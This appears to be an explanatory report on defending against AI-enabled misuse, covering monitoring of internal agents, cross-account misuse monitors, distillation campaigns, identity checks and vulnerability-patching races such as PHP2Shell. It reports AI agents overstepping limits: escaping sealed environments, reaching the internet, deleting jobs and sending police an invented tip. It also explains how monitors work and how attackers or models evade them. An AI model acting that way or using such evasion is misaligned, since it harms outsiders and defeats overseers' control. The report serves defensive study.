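Anthropic first worked on coverage, and by August 31 it had extended offline monitoring to most of the remaining internal work by agents using its most advanced models. It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, which should make cases like the deleted jobs less common.

Anthropic also moved some monitoring from after the action to before it. It had previously reviewed only a sample of most test transcripts, after the tests had finished. A new classifier detects when a model aggressively tests the limits of its environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic built a similar classifier for training, where it had to take extra care because a model that loses reward whenever a monitor catches it may learn to evade the monitor instead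 of avoiding the behavior.

Outside organizations that test models with reduced safeguards now have to run the tests without internet access by default, check this before each evaluation, confirm that the task has a permitted solution, and state in the instructions what the model may not do. They also have to monitor each run continuously and stop it if the model goes beyond those limits.

In October, Anthropic added further safeguards after finding more cases in which its models had acted improperly on real websites. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) describes one in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was supposed to demonstrate how to use web pages but sent the police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Its instructions ruled out several sensitive actions but didn't mention submitting forms. Anthropic restricted internet access in all its internal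 evaluations until it could confirm that its controls worked. It has also added live monitoring to web-search tests that still need a connection, according to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

Cutting agents off from the internet scales better than monitoring them, because nobody has to judge each action. A test environment with no route to the internet protects outsiders whether it hosts one run or a million. Anthropic believes the summer's break-ins would not have happened if its partner's environments had been sealed as intended. But isolation can also fail. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a sealed environment through a previously unknown flaw, and every copy could use such a flaw until someone fixed it. Agents that do a company's daily work also can't be sealed off completely, because they need access to its code and computers.

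## Can defenders connect attempts spread over many accounts?

An AI company knows which agents are its own, but it often can't tell which customer accounts belong to the same person. An attacker can open many accounts and do a small part of a harmful project in each. Each conversation may then look like ordinary work, so a screen that checks conversations one at a time has little to flag.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 case in which attackers used Anthropic's coding agent against thirty targets around the world. The individual tasks looked like routine defensive work, and Anthropic identified the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions. In the paper's tests, a standard monitor caught nearly every hacking project that stayed within one conversation, with a modest false alarm rate, but caught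 about 20% when the work was spread over several accounts.

### Grouping requests as they arrive

Brown and colleagues' monitor first runs an ordinary check that gives each request a suspicion score between 0 and 1. Another model then converts the conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The monitor compares this embedding with the average embedding of each existing group of conversations. It adds the request to the closest group, or starts a new group if none is close enough.

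For each group, the service keeps a record of suspicious requests, whichever accounts they came from. When enough suspicion has built up, a language model reads the most suspicious requests together and judges whether they belong to one attack. If so, the service refuses the current request. The service also consults the language model when a single request looks suspicious but not bad enough to refuse outright.

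Suspicion scores add up across a group of requests. Suppose a group triggers a review when its five highest scores total at least 2. Five requests that score 0.5 each would trigger a review, although none of them would attract attention alone. The language model reads so few requests that about 99% pass through with almost no extra delay.

Grouping also reduces the number of comparisons. For a million requests, comparing each one with 1,000 group averages takes a billion comparisons, instead of the 500 billion needed to compare every pair. As long as the number of groups stays constant, ten times as much traffic takes ten times as many comparisons, rather than a hundred times as many. If the number of groups grows as fast as the number of requests, the number of comparisons grows with the square of traffic, though from a lower starting point.

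### What happens as harmless traffic grows

Brown and colleagues tested the monitor by hiding attacks among records of harmless coding and web-browsing work. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75% | 2.72% |
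| 10 | Cross-account | 81–87% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 66% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard, more sensitive setting | 85% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Cross-account, more sensitive setting | 85% | 4.30% |

According to Brown and colleagues, the advantage persists but narrows as harmless traffic becomes very large. The narrowing is easier to see in the false alarms, since the 11-point gap between 66% and 55% comes from a stricter setting than the earlier figures and doesn't show it. To catch roughly 85% of campaigns, the cross-account monitor had to refuse about 3% of harmless conversations at the lower traffic level and 4.3% at the higher one. It still refused fewer than half as many as the standard monitor and caught campaigns about 30% earlier.

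One likely reason for the decline is that larger groups contain more harmless requests that look suspicious. If one harmless request in 1,000 scores above 0.5, a group of 1,000 contains one such request on average, and a group of 10,000 contains ten. As groups grow, a fixed threshold that works for small ones would eventually send every group for review.

Detecting attempts is much harder on a real service than in this test. In the earlier illustration of a large service, one request in ten million was a real attempt, which is 100,000 times rarer than the one in a hundred in this test. The false alarm rates are also too high for general use. At a rate of 1.47%, a service with 100 million harmless conversations a day would refuse almost 1.5 million of them. Some of these false alarms are due to the test's setup, which used a small, older model as the judge and a deliberately strict policy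 on hacking. A better judge would probably help both monitors.

The results against attackers who adapted were more encouraging. Six testers who could see the monitor's scores and groups spent two months attacking it, using 1,159 user identities. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variations of the same trick across accounts. It flagged a harmful request more often when there was more related activity in other sessions. An attacker who has to try many times therefore leaves more evidence, though Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who works very hard to disguise the activity can still complete part of a task.

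### Ordinary users also move together

Khilar (2026) argues in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* that a monitor can spot a campaign only when its accounts look more unusual as a group than any set of ordinary accounts active in the same week. Ordinary accounts can also send similar requests. For example, hundreds of students may ask about the same homework problem on the same evening, and a company's scripts may send near-identical requests from several accounts.

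Khilar studied distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk and trains another model to imitate them. The study's monitor used only the accounts' queries, with no payment or network data. On 17 weeks of real chat traffic not used to design it, the monitor caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. Monitors that evaluated each account separately caught almost nothing.

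However, the 50 attacking accounts made up between 14% and 50% of the accounts in each test. They would make up only 0.05% of 100,000 accounts. When the attackers' share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and reliable enough to use. In tests with larger populations, the attackers' accounts, taken together, were still unusual enough to set off the alarm, but the detector no longer picked out the right accounts to examine.

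The monitor also couldn't distinguish copying from harmless testing. When a simulated customer ran a standard set of mathematics questions from three or ten accounts, the monitor raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks, as often as it did for a real copying campaign.

Other information, such as payment records or network addresses, could reveal some of a campaign's accounts. In a test where the defender already knew 30% of the accounts, Khilar's method found nearly all the rest, although the test also assumed that the defender knew the campaign's size.

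Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude, or roughly 670 per account. The company says it traced the campaigns through shared payment methods, synchronized timing, network addresses and details attached to the requests. It caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, but when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

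No company sees all of an attack that also uses its competitors' services. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA jointly warned about such campaigns. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies described systems that route millions of requests across different accounts and platforms. Anthropic now shares technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud companies and the authorities.

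### The price of an identity

Banning an account does little if the attacker can replace it cheaply. One network in Anthropic's investigation ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those the company banned. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that stopping attackers who use unconnected accounts requires something beyond the requests themselves, such as independent evidence linking the accounts or a cost on new identities and retries.

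When defenders ban accounts, an attacker has to keep buying new ones, so the attacker's costs grow in proportion to the number of attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of getting the account banned, so that an account lasts about 100 attempts. A million attempts then use up about 10,000 accounts, which cost the attacker $1,500 at 15 cents each. If each account required a new identity costing $50, the attacker would pay $500,000.

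The attacker may pay less than the defender expects, though, because one phone number can often verify several accounts. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, worked out how much difference this makes. If a number costs K and supports m accounts, and each account has other costs of c, a defender who assumes one number per account overestimates the attacker's cost by a factor of up to

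(K + c)/(K/m + c).

If a SIM card costs 14 cents and supports five accounts, and other costs are about half a cent per account, the factor is 4.3. If the SIM card costs 42 cents, anyone who needs just one account can buy a one-time verification code for 14 cents instead, and the factor falls to 1.6.

These prices date from 2013 and 2014, and Maleki and colleagues could not find a complete set of current ones. At those prices, verifying 24,000 accounts would cost about $3,500 if each were verified separately, or $800 to $2,200 if accounts shared SIM cards. An AI developer could easily afford either, so phone checks alone are unlikely to stop a well-funded campaign.

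Raising the price can also hurt honest users. The next table shows how several changes would affect an attacker who needs 60 accounts and an honest user who needs one, when SIM cards cost 42 cents.

| Change | Added cost to the attacker | Added cost to the honest user |
|---|---|---|
| One-time codes cost 1 cent more | None | 1 cent |
| SIM cards cost 1 cent more | 12 cents | None |
| Every account costs 1 cent more | 60 cents | 1 cent |
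| No more than three accounts per number | $3.36 | None |

The limit on sharing works best here because it eliminates the attacker's saving. The model leaves out the inconvenience to a family or small business that keeps several accounts on one phone. Services sometimes loosen such limits for good reasons. In 2023, Tor raised the number of servers it accepts per internet address from two to eight. Maleki and colleagues estimate that this cut the cost of controlling a quarter of one group of its servers by between 8% and 72%, depending on how much an address costs compared with running a server.

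### Catching the person instead of every request

If a harmful project takes many requests and a ban is hard to get around, a defender doesn't need to catch most of the requests. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, based a proposal on this idea in *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, written when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were current. The proposal was meant to work even if users could still trick individual models into misbehaving.

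For biology, the developer would remove dangerous material from its main model's training data and offer a separate model to people who need it. Those users would have to show a passport or similar document and might pay five times the normal price. Several different AI monitors would check their requests, and human experts would review the most suspicious ones. The developer would permanently ban anyone caught seeking a weapon and refer them to the FBI. It would also ban users for trying to jailbreak the model, which would make it hard to practice evading the monitors.

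Redwood Research gives an example in which making a weapon takes 100 requests and the monitors have only a 5% chance of catching each one. The chance of catching the user before the last request is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. That chance depends heavily on how many requests the harm takes.

| Requests needed | Chance of catching the user at 5% per request | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
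| 10 | 40% | 10% | 1% |
| 30 | 79% | 26% | 3% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |

Redwood assumes that a bioweapon would take at least hundreds of requests, because the people it worries about would need the equivalent of many hours of expert advice. It acknowledges that one to 30 requests could be dangerous if a few very good answers are enough. The plan is much weaker in that case. The calculation also treats each request as a separate chance of detection, so it greatly underestimates how well a user could do after finding a blind spot shared by all the monitors.

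More attackers would also make the plan more likely to fail. Each has about a 0.6% chance of finishing 100 requests undetected, so if 200 tried, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 70%. Under Redwood's plan, if the FBI had more than three open investigations into users of the model, the developer would have to shut it down or make the monitoring much more reliable. If the attackers came one after another, the chance of a success before the fourth arrest would be only about 2%. The rule would help much less if all 200 were already at work when the first case came to light, or if human review took weeks.

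The reviews themselves look affordable. At $2.50 each, reviewing 0.1% of requests adds a quarter of a cent to the cost of every request, and reviewing 1% adds 2.5 cents. Expert biologists would charge more, but charging five times the normal price of about 6 cents would bring in about 24 cents more per request, enough to cover much higher fees.

Cybercrime is different, in Redwood's view, because thousands of people already hack for a living and AI mainly makes their work cheaper. Letting no more than 100,000 criminal requests through might be enough to keep the added damage below $100 million. That implies an average loss of $1,000 per request, so a defender can miss many without a catastrophe. This tolerance helps because hacking ability is hard to separate from ordinary programming, and a developer may not be able to demand a passport from every programmer. Redwood would start with cheap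 monitoring and occasional human review, estimate the total damage, and add identity checks if the damage passed a threshold.

This part of the proposal is less convincing now. Redwood's reasoning depended on models not being vastly better than human hackers, and Brown and colleagues note that models can now find thousands of serious software flaws. A single request can also accomplish more than it used to, since an agent can work for hours on one instruction. A criminal may need far fewer than 100,000 requests to do $100 million of damage, which brings cybercrime closer to the biological case. Counting the agent's actions would measure exposure better than counting requests.

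### How long to keep the records

A company can connect today's request with one from three weeks ago only if it still has a record of the earlier one. For this reason, Anthropic introduced 30-day retention for business customers with Claude Fable 5. Many had previously used its models under zero data retention, under which Anthropic deleted requests and answers as soon as it had processed them.

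Thirty days is enough to catch some attackers and not others. Someone who makes 30 requests a day produces 900 in that time. By the earlier estimate of how many events reveal an attacker, this would expose one whose requests look suspicious 3% of the time, which takes about 365 events, but not one at 2%, which takes about 1,180. Khilar gives a similar rule for campaigns that continue week after week. The average number of weeks needed to detect one is about

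ln(1/α)/D,

where α is the false alarm rate the defender accepts and D measures how much a week with the campaign differs statistically from a week without it. If α is 1% and D is 0.1, detection takes about 46 weeks. A company could keep weekly scores for that long after deleting the conversations, which would protect privacy better than keeping everything, but nobody could then go back to reread the evidence.

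Banks, hospitals and law firms had practical objections to the 30-day rule. Many operate under laws that restrict who may see legal advice, medical information or unpublished financial results, and some would have had to notify all their own clients that another company now held their data. In response, Anthropic lets these customers' own staff review what Anthropic's automated systems flag. The customers can also hold the records themselves, under their own encryption keys. This may make it harder to connect the parts of an attack that runs through several customers, since each would hold only some of the evidence.

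According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, 30-day data retention was still the default for its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2, in November 2026. While the new storage system was being introduced, eligible customers could use some of these models for internal work with zero retention. Individual requests from those customers were still checked, but a pattern spread over many days would be harder to find.

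OpenAI hopes to avoid the trade-off with a planned system that would find misuse without showing content to staff. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that the system would send the company only a narrowly defined warning. If this works, it would remove much of the reason for letting AI company staff read stored conversations. But a brief warning may not be enough to decide whether to ban someone. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers, after written notice, when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks.

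### Who has to show a passport?

Identity checks make bans harder to evade because a person can't replace a passport as easily as an email address. Anthropic's check, described in *Identity verification on Claude*, requires an original government photo ID and doesn't accept photocopies, digital IDs or student cards. An outside company, Persona, processes the documents for Anthropic.

Identity checks exclude people who have no accepted document, and they create a collection of sensitive records that thieves would want. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* reports that privacy advocates object to AI companies gathering identity data from millions of people as a condition of access. The US Government Accountability Office has also warned about concentrating such data with vendors. Anthropic hasn't said how many users will have to verify their identity,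 but its description suggests that the checks will be selective.

Mistakes matter more when a ban is hard to escape. If a service with 100 million users wrongly banned one in 10,000 each year, 10,000 people would lose access annually, and those who had shown a passport couldn't simply open another account. A service that relies on lasting bans therefore needs an appeals process staffed by people.

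Identity checks are most justified where a small number of requests could do great harm and few honest users need to make such requests. Advanced virology fits that description much better than general programming. Requiring a passport for every chatbot account would burden everyone, while a determined criminal could still use a stolen identity or pay someone else to pass the check.

### Attempts that no provider sees

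None of this applies to open-weight models, because an attacker can download the weights and run the model without an account, a monitor or a record that a company could search. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the strongest public models by some months.

Unseen attempts limit what monitoring can achieve. Suppose 10% of attempts use downloaded models, which AI companies can't monitor, and are just as likely to succeed as the rest. Even if the companies blocked every attempt they could see, the expected number of successes would fall only to a tenth, enough to offset a tenfold rise in attempts. If the downloaded models were weaker and their attempts only a tenth as likely to succeed, blocking every visible attempt would cut expected successes about 91-fold. Monitoring therefore becomes less valuable as downloadable models catch up with the ones companies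 can monitor.

The separation isn't complete, because an attacker can combine the two kinds of model. Brown and colleagues found that an open-weight model solved none of a set of hard hacking exercises by itself, but 37% to 40% with help from a stronger model that OpenAI hosts. The company hosting the stronger model has a chance to notice that model's share of the work, and cross-account monitoring is meant for this situation.

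Cross-account monitoring may also help developers keep their lead over competitors. Anthropic argues that distillation lets competitors acquire abilities in a fraction of the time needed to develop them, usually without the original safeguards, and that the danger grows if they then publish the weights. In Khilar's tests, a small model trained through a campaign that escaped every detector gained at most 42% as much ability as one trained through an easily detectable campaign. If that holds for larger models, monitoring slows copying even when it fails to catch the copier, because a campaign that stays hidden yields much less ability.

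Redwood's proposal explicitly excludes open models. It suggests that developers should not publish the weights of a model that makes bioweapons substantially easier to build until strong biological defenses exist, or until other steps in making a weapon are difficult enough. At the current lag, other defenders have only months between a dangerous ability's release on a monitored service and its arrival in a model that anyone can download. After that, how many attempts an attacker can make depends on how much computing they can afford, and defenders have to stop those attempts at the target, for instance by repairing the software beforehand.

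## Can software be repaired as fast as automated attackers find its flaws?

An attacker who runs a downloaded model still needs a way into the target, often a flaw in the target's software. Fixing these flaws could stop any number of attacks that rely on them, as long as defenders find the flaws and install the fixes before attackers use them.

### Can defenders find the flaws first?

A program contains a limited number of flaws, and the model of hacking in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* starts from that fact. An attacker and a defender both search a program with N flaws. The attacker wants a zero-day, a flaw that the attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. If the attacker finds A flaws and the defender finds D, and each finds a random selection, the expected number of zero-days is

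A × (N − D)/N.

If a program has ten flaws and attackers and defenders search equally hard, the expected number of zero-days rises to 2.5 when each side finds five flaws, then drops to zero when each finds all ten. For this reason, Garfinkel and Dafoe expect better search tools to help attackers at first and defenders later.

Their formula assumes that every hour of searching turns up the same number of flaws until none are left. The last few flaws are probably harder to find, so a more cautious version gives each side a 1 − e^(−x) chance of finding any particular flaw, where x is its effort. The share of flaws that the attacker knows and the defender has missed is then

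(1 − e^(−x)) × e^(−x).

This share also peaks at a quarter, when each side finds half the flaws. After that it keeps falling but never quite reaches zero.

If k attackers each search independently and as hard as the defender, the first factor becomes 1 − e^(−kx). The next table applies this formula to a program with 1,000 flaws.

| Effort of each searcher (x) | Flaws the defender misses | Zero-days with 1 attacker | With 10 attackers | With 1,000 attackers |
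|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 905 | 86 | 572 | 905 |
| 0.7 | 497 | 250 | 496 | 497 |
| 2 | 135 | 117 | 135 | 135 |
| 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

A thousand attackers find practically everything the defender misses, so another thousand would make almost no difference. At that point only the defender's own coverage matters, so better search tools help the defender even if attackers get them too. The defender needs 2.3 more units of effort to cut the missed flaws to a tenth, whether it faces a thousand attackers or a million.

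The defender does better still if both sides tend to find the same flaws, since a flaw that both know is not a zero-day. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought automated tools might find the same flaws more often than human searchers do. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), an analysis for the security company VulnCheck, provides a little evidence of this overlap, since in 18 cases developers had already fixed a flaw by the time Anthropic reported it to them. But overlap helps less against an attacker with a better model, who would find flaws that the defender's model misses.

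The model also favors the defender by assuming that no new flaws appear during the search and that a flaw becomes harmless as soon as the defender finds it.

### From a known flaw to an installed fix

After someone reports a flaw, a developer has to confirm it, write a change that closes it, check that the change breaks nothing else, and publish a new version. Then everyone who runs the software has to install that version on each of their systems. The work of developing a fix doesn't grow with the number of attackers, but every flaw needs its own fix.

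The security company Tuskira estimates that a business takes three to five months to go from a private report to an installed fix, according to Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security*. Testing alone commonly takes two to six weeks, because a stricter check on incoming data may reject data that worked before. Other software often contains copies of the flawed code, so one flaw in ImageMagick, a program for processing images, can spread to 18 or more other packages. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes a 16-year-old flaw in code used by nearly every maker of firmware, the software that starts a computer before its operating system loads. Each maker has to pass the repair on to its own customers.

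Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, so they can exploit it on systems that haven't installed the fix. Suppose attackers break into each unrepaired system at a rate of r per day, and half of the remaining unrepaired systems install the fix every h days. Systems then install the fix at a rate of δ = 0.69/h per day, and attackers break into a share r/(r + δ) of them before they are repaired.

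| Average time before attackers break into an unrepaired system | Systems lost if half install every 10 days | Every day | Every 2.4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 days | 1.4% | 0.14% | 0.014% |
| 100 days | 12.6% | 1.4% | 0.14% |
| 10 days | 59% | 12.6% | 1.4% |

If attackers make attempts ten times as fast, owners have to install fixes ten times as fast to keep their losses the same. If a tenth of owners never install the fix, attackers eventually reach nearly all of their systems, however quickly everyone else acts.

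Defenders can improve their chances by first repairing the systems that attackers can reach. Tuskira gives the example of a company that runs 1,200 copies of the web server nginx when a critical flaw is found in an nginx module. Only three copies have the module switched on in a vulnerable form, face the public internet and lack a filter in front. The company can repair those three immediately and the others at its normal pace.

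### When flaws arrive faster than repairs

New flaws appear while developers are still repairing the old ones. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models unrepaired flaws as a queue. A flaw joins the queue when someone creates or discovers it, and leaves when a defender repairs it or an attacker exploits it. In the paper's basic example, defenders have a fixed repair capacity, while attacks increase with the length of the queue because attackers have more flaws to exploit.

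In one simulation, 100 flaws arrive per unit of time. If defenders can repair exactly 100, attackers still exploit about 7, because flaws arrive irregularly and some have to wait for repair. Doubling repair capacity to 200 cuts the number exploited to 0.29, about a 23-fold reduction.

When defenders can't repair flaws as fast as they arrive, attackers exploit the rest in the long run. Attacks increase with the length of the queue of unrepaired flaws, so the queue eventually stops growing, when repairs and exploits together equal arrivals. The table applies this to an example in which AI makes attackers, defenders, or both four times as fast and also quadruples the number of flaws that arrive.

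| Case | Flaws arriving | Repair capacity | Flaws exploited, minimum from bookkeeping | Flaws exploited, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.06 |
| AI on both sides | 20 | 10 | 10 | 8.24 |
| AI for attackers only | 20 | 2.5 | 17.5 | 13.23 |

Yun and colleagues report figures 18% to 24% below the minimum, perhaps because their simulation drops some flaws when the queue gets long. Either way, successful attacks rise six- or sevenfold if only attackers get AI. If both sides get it, attackers still exploit the same share of flaws as before, but four times as many flaws per year.

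The increase in the second case lasts only if flaws keep arriving four times as fast. If AI is mostly uncovering a limited stock of old flaws, the stock runs out in a quarter of the time, and attackers exploit no more flaws in total than before. The long-run effect then depends on how many flaws new code contains. AI writes much of that code and can also check it before release.

This model is too pessimistic in assuming that attackers eventually exploit every unrepaired flaw, since real flaws can sit unnoticed for years. But it probably understates how unevenly repairs happen. Yun and colleagues examined 4,410 flaws in 260 open-source projects and found that very long repair delays were far more common than a simple queue would produce. In a replay of those records, a program that learned when to put more effort into repairs cut the average number of unrepaired flaws by more than 90% on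 the same total budget. Real projects would find that hard to copy, because a volunteer who knows one program well can't simply move to another when its queue grows.

### What happened when AI found thousands of flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, in which it and about 50 partners used Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, to look for flaws in important software. Within weeks they found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says software security used to be limited by how fast flaws could be found, and is now limited by how fast they can be verified, reported and repaired.

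Tuskira analyzed about the first nine weeks of the project's reports to open-source developers and counted about 25 verified flaws a day, compared with about 1.5 repairs a day. Anthropic also publishes running totals. Openwall (2026) quoted the May figures, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
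| Known repairs | 97 | 629 |
| Share repaired | 6% | 12% |
| No known repair | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and developers repaired about 3.2. The ratio of reports to repairs fell from more than 16 to less than 7, so repair sped up, but the backlog still tripled.

Delay explains only part of the gap. A flaw reported in October may well be fixed in December, but even if all 629 repairs had gone to the oldest reports, 60% of the flaws reported by May 22 would have had no known repair more than five months later. Developers conventionally get 90 days before the finder publishes the details.

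By November, the models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, and people had reported only 13% of them to developers. Reporting the rest at 21 a day would take more than four years, though many of the candidates may not deserve a report.

The totals could make the problem look worse than it is. Some developers repair flaws without announcing it, so the repair count is probably too low. Garrity found that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 repairs, while its detailed ledger listed only 202, along with 245 findings that Anthropic had withdrawn. Claude rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical in severity, but developers rated only 51.3% of the same findings that severe. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found the data suspicious and criticized Anthropic for not releasing details.

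Outside security firms confirmed 94% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed, so most of the flaws seem to be real. But the 94% includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that developers don't intend to fix. Nearly two-thirds of the reports that reached developers had not gone through this review. The backlog of flaws that a criminal could use is therefore smaller than 4,458, and nobody outside the projects knows by how much.

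### Why repair is slow

Writing the fix does not seem to be the main obstacle. In three weeks, companies used Claude Opus 4.7 to repair more than 2,100 flaws in their own code, or about 100 a day. Mozilla fixed 271 in a single version of Firefox. These numbers aren't directly comparable with the open-source ones, because the 2,100 repairs came from an unknown number of companies. But Anthropic offers a plausible reason for the difference, which is that a company can change its own code as soon as its staff agree, while volunteer maintainers must approve most open-source fixes.

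Maintainers acknowledge reports quickly, with a median time of about five hours according to Tuskira. But several maintainers told Anthropic they had no capacity to spare, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

Even widely used software may have few people maintaining it. PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, is supported by a foundation whose only full-time employee is its director, according to Root.cz's *PHP Foundation je podfinancovaná, má jen jednoho zaměstnance na plný úvazek*. The other 14 people mostly work part-time. The foundation receives almost twice as many proposed code changes as a year ago, but the number of developers hasn't doubled. Daubois (2026) explains in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that the team gives no verdict on a report until a member has read it and tried to reproduce the problem.

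Maintainers therefore have to spend time checking every report, including the bad ones, much as people at an AI company have to review alerts. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a widely used program for transferring data, curl's maintainer Daniel Stenberg received five findings. Three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real security flaw. At that rate, a maintainer checks five reports for every flaw worth repairing. If 94% of reports were real and useful, the maintainer would check barely more than one report per flaw.

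A better bug report saves some of that time. The PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026) describes an engineer who uses AI to scan other PHP projects, then concentrates on writing short programs that reproduce each suspected flaw. The projects' maintainers, who know the code, run these programs and decide whether each flaw is real, without having to work out how to trigger it.

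### Clearinghouses and coalitions

Several teams using similar AI models may each report the same flaw. The US government's answer is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse the White House announced in July 2026. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) explains that the Treasury, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Department of War run it with companies that volunteer. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, Gold Eagle collects reports of flaws found with AI, checks them, removes duplicates and passes the rest to CISA's existing system for notifying software makers.

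A clearinghouse should spare maintainers some reading, but it gives them no extra staff. If maintainers spend half their time checking reports and a clearinghouse halves that work, they would have 50% more time for repairs. The 3.2 repairs a day in Anthropic's figures would then rise to about 4.9, still less than a quarter of the 21 new reports.

Critics raised this problem when the program began. In Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs says that security teams already had more repair work than they could finish, and that coordination doesn't add engineers to do it. CISA lists more than 1,600 flaws that attackers are known to have used and sets deadlines for federal agencies to repair them, but Krell notes that agencies are missing those deadlines. Experts who spoke to Geller (2026) for *AI-powered vulnerability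 clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* considered the government's promises overblown, but thought Gold Eagle could help organizations decide what to repair first when they can't repair everything.

Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* lists two industry efforts, a Linux Foundation project to secure important open-source software with AI and the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose tools are meant to find flaws and help manage fixes. Anthropic is also working with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project that will help maintainers process reports. So far these programs have mostly announced plans, and there seem to be no public figures for how many flaws any of them, or Gold Eagle, has helped repair. The useful measure would be the time from report to installed fix, because the number of flaws found or shared could rise even as fixes take longer.

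### The PHP emergency

In October 2026, attackers and defenders raced each other over two flaws in PHP known as PHP2Shell. A web server that runs out of memory at the wrong moment can leave behind half-finished data, which PHP later treats as complete. An attacker who controls its contents may be able to take over the server without logging in.

An outside audit had pointed to one of the flaws in 2024. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) quotes the PHP Foundation's explanation of why nobody fixed it. Each possible repair risked breaking other software, the security team worked by consensus and feared choosing wrongly, and nobody knew how to use the flaw to take over a server. Work on a fix stopped and started for months. In August 2026, researchers at the security company Calif, with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, showed that such an attack was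 possible. AI therefore helped show that an old, apparently minor flaw was urgent, and defenders learned this before there was any sign of an attack.

Developers planned to release the fix on October 22 and keep the details private until then, but the details did not stay secret. The timeline below draws on *PHP2Shell* by Fastly, a company that filters web traffic, and on Amazon's findings as quoted in *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites* (Richter, 2026).

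| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| October 17 | Someone tries the attack on one of Amazon's decoy servers |
| October 20, about 15:00 | The flaws' reference numbers spread on social media |
| October 20, 19:30 | PHP moves the release forward by a day |
| October 20, about 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of the attack by mistake |
| October 21, 03:59 | Fastly sees the first scanning tool named after the flaws |
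| October 21, 14:00 | PHP releases the fix |

Attackers, or at least people scanning for targets, had a head start of about ten hours on the public fix, and one had four days. Cloudflare, which protects many websites, counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours after it, and millions by that night. Hackaday notes that AI tools have cut the time from leaked details to a working attack to hours, so leaking a flaw before the fix is out does more harm than it used to.

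People installed the fix much more slowly than attackers tried to exploit the flaw. On October 23, more than 34.4 million PHP installations were still vulnerable, according to Censys scanning figures in Root.cz's *Miliony pokusů o zneužití chyby PHP2Shell, úspěšné napadení zatím nikdo nepotvrdil*. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) reports that 73% of installations ran versions that PHP no longer supported. The security team also published fixes for some of those versions, but mainly for people who could build PHP from source. In Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026), the forensics expert Hal Pomeranz predicts that many devices with PHP built in will never receive a fix.

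Even so, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported about three weeks later that millions of attempts had led to only a handful of confirmed break-ins. The largest was a campaign, described in Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on*, that took control of 24 Palo Alto Networks firewalls, whose management pages run on PHP. Other break-ins may still come to light.

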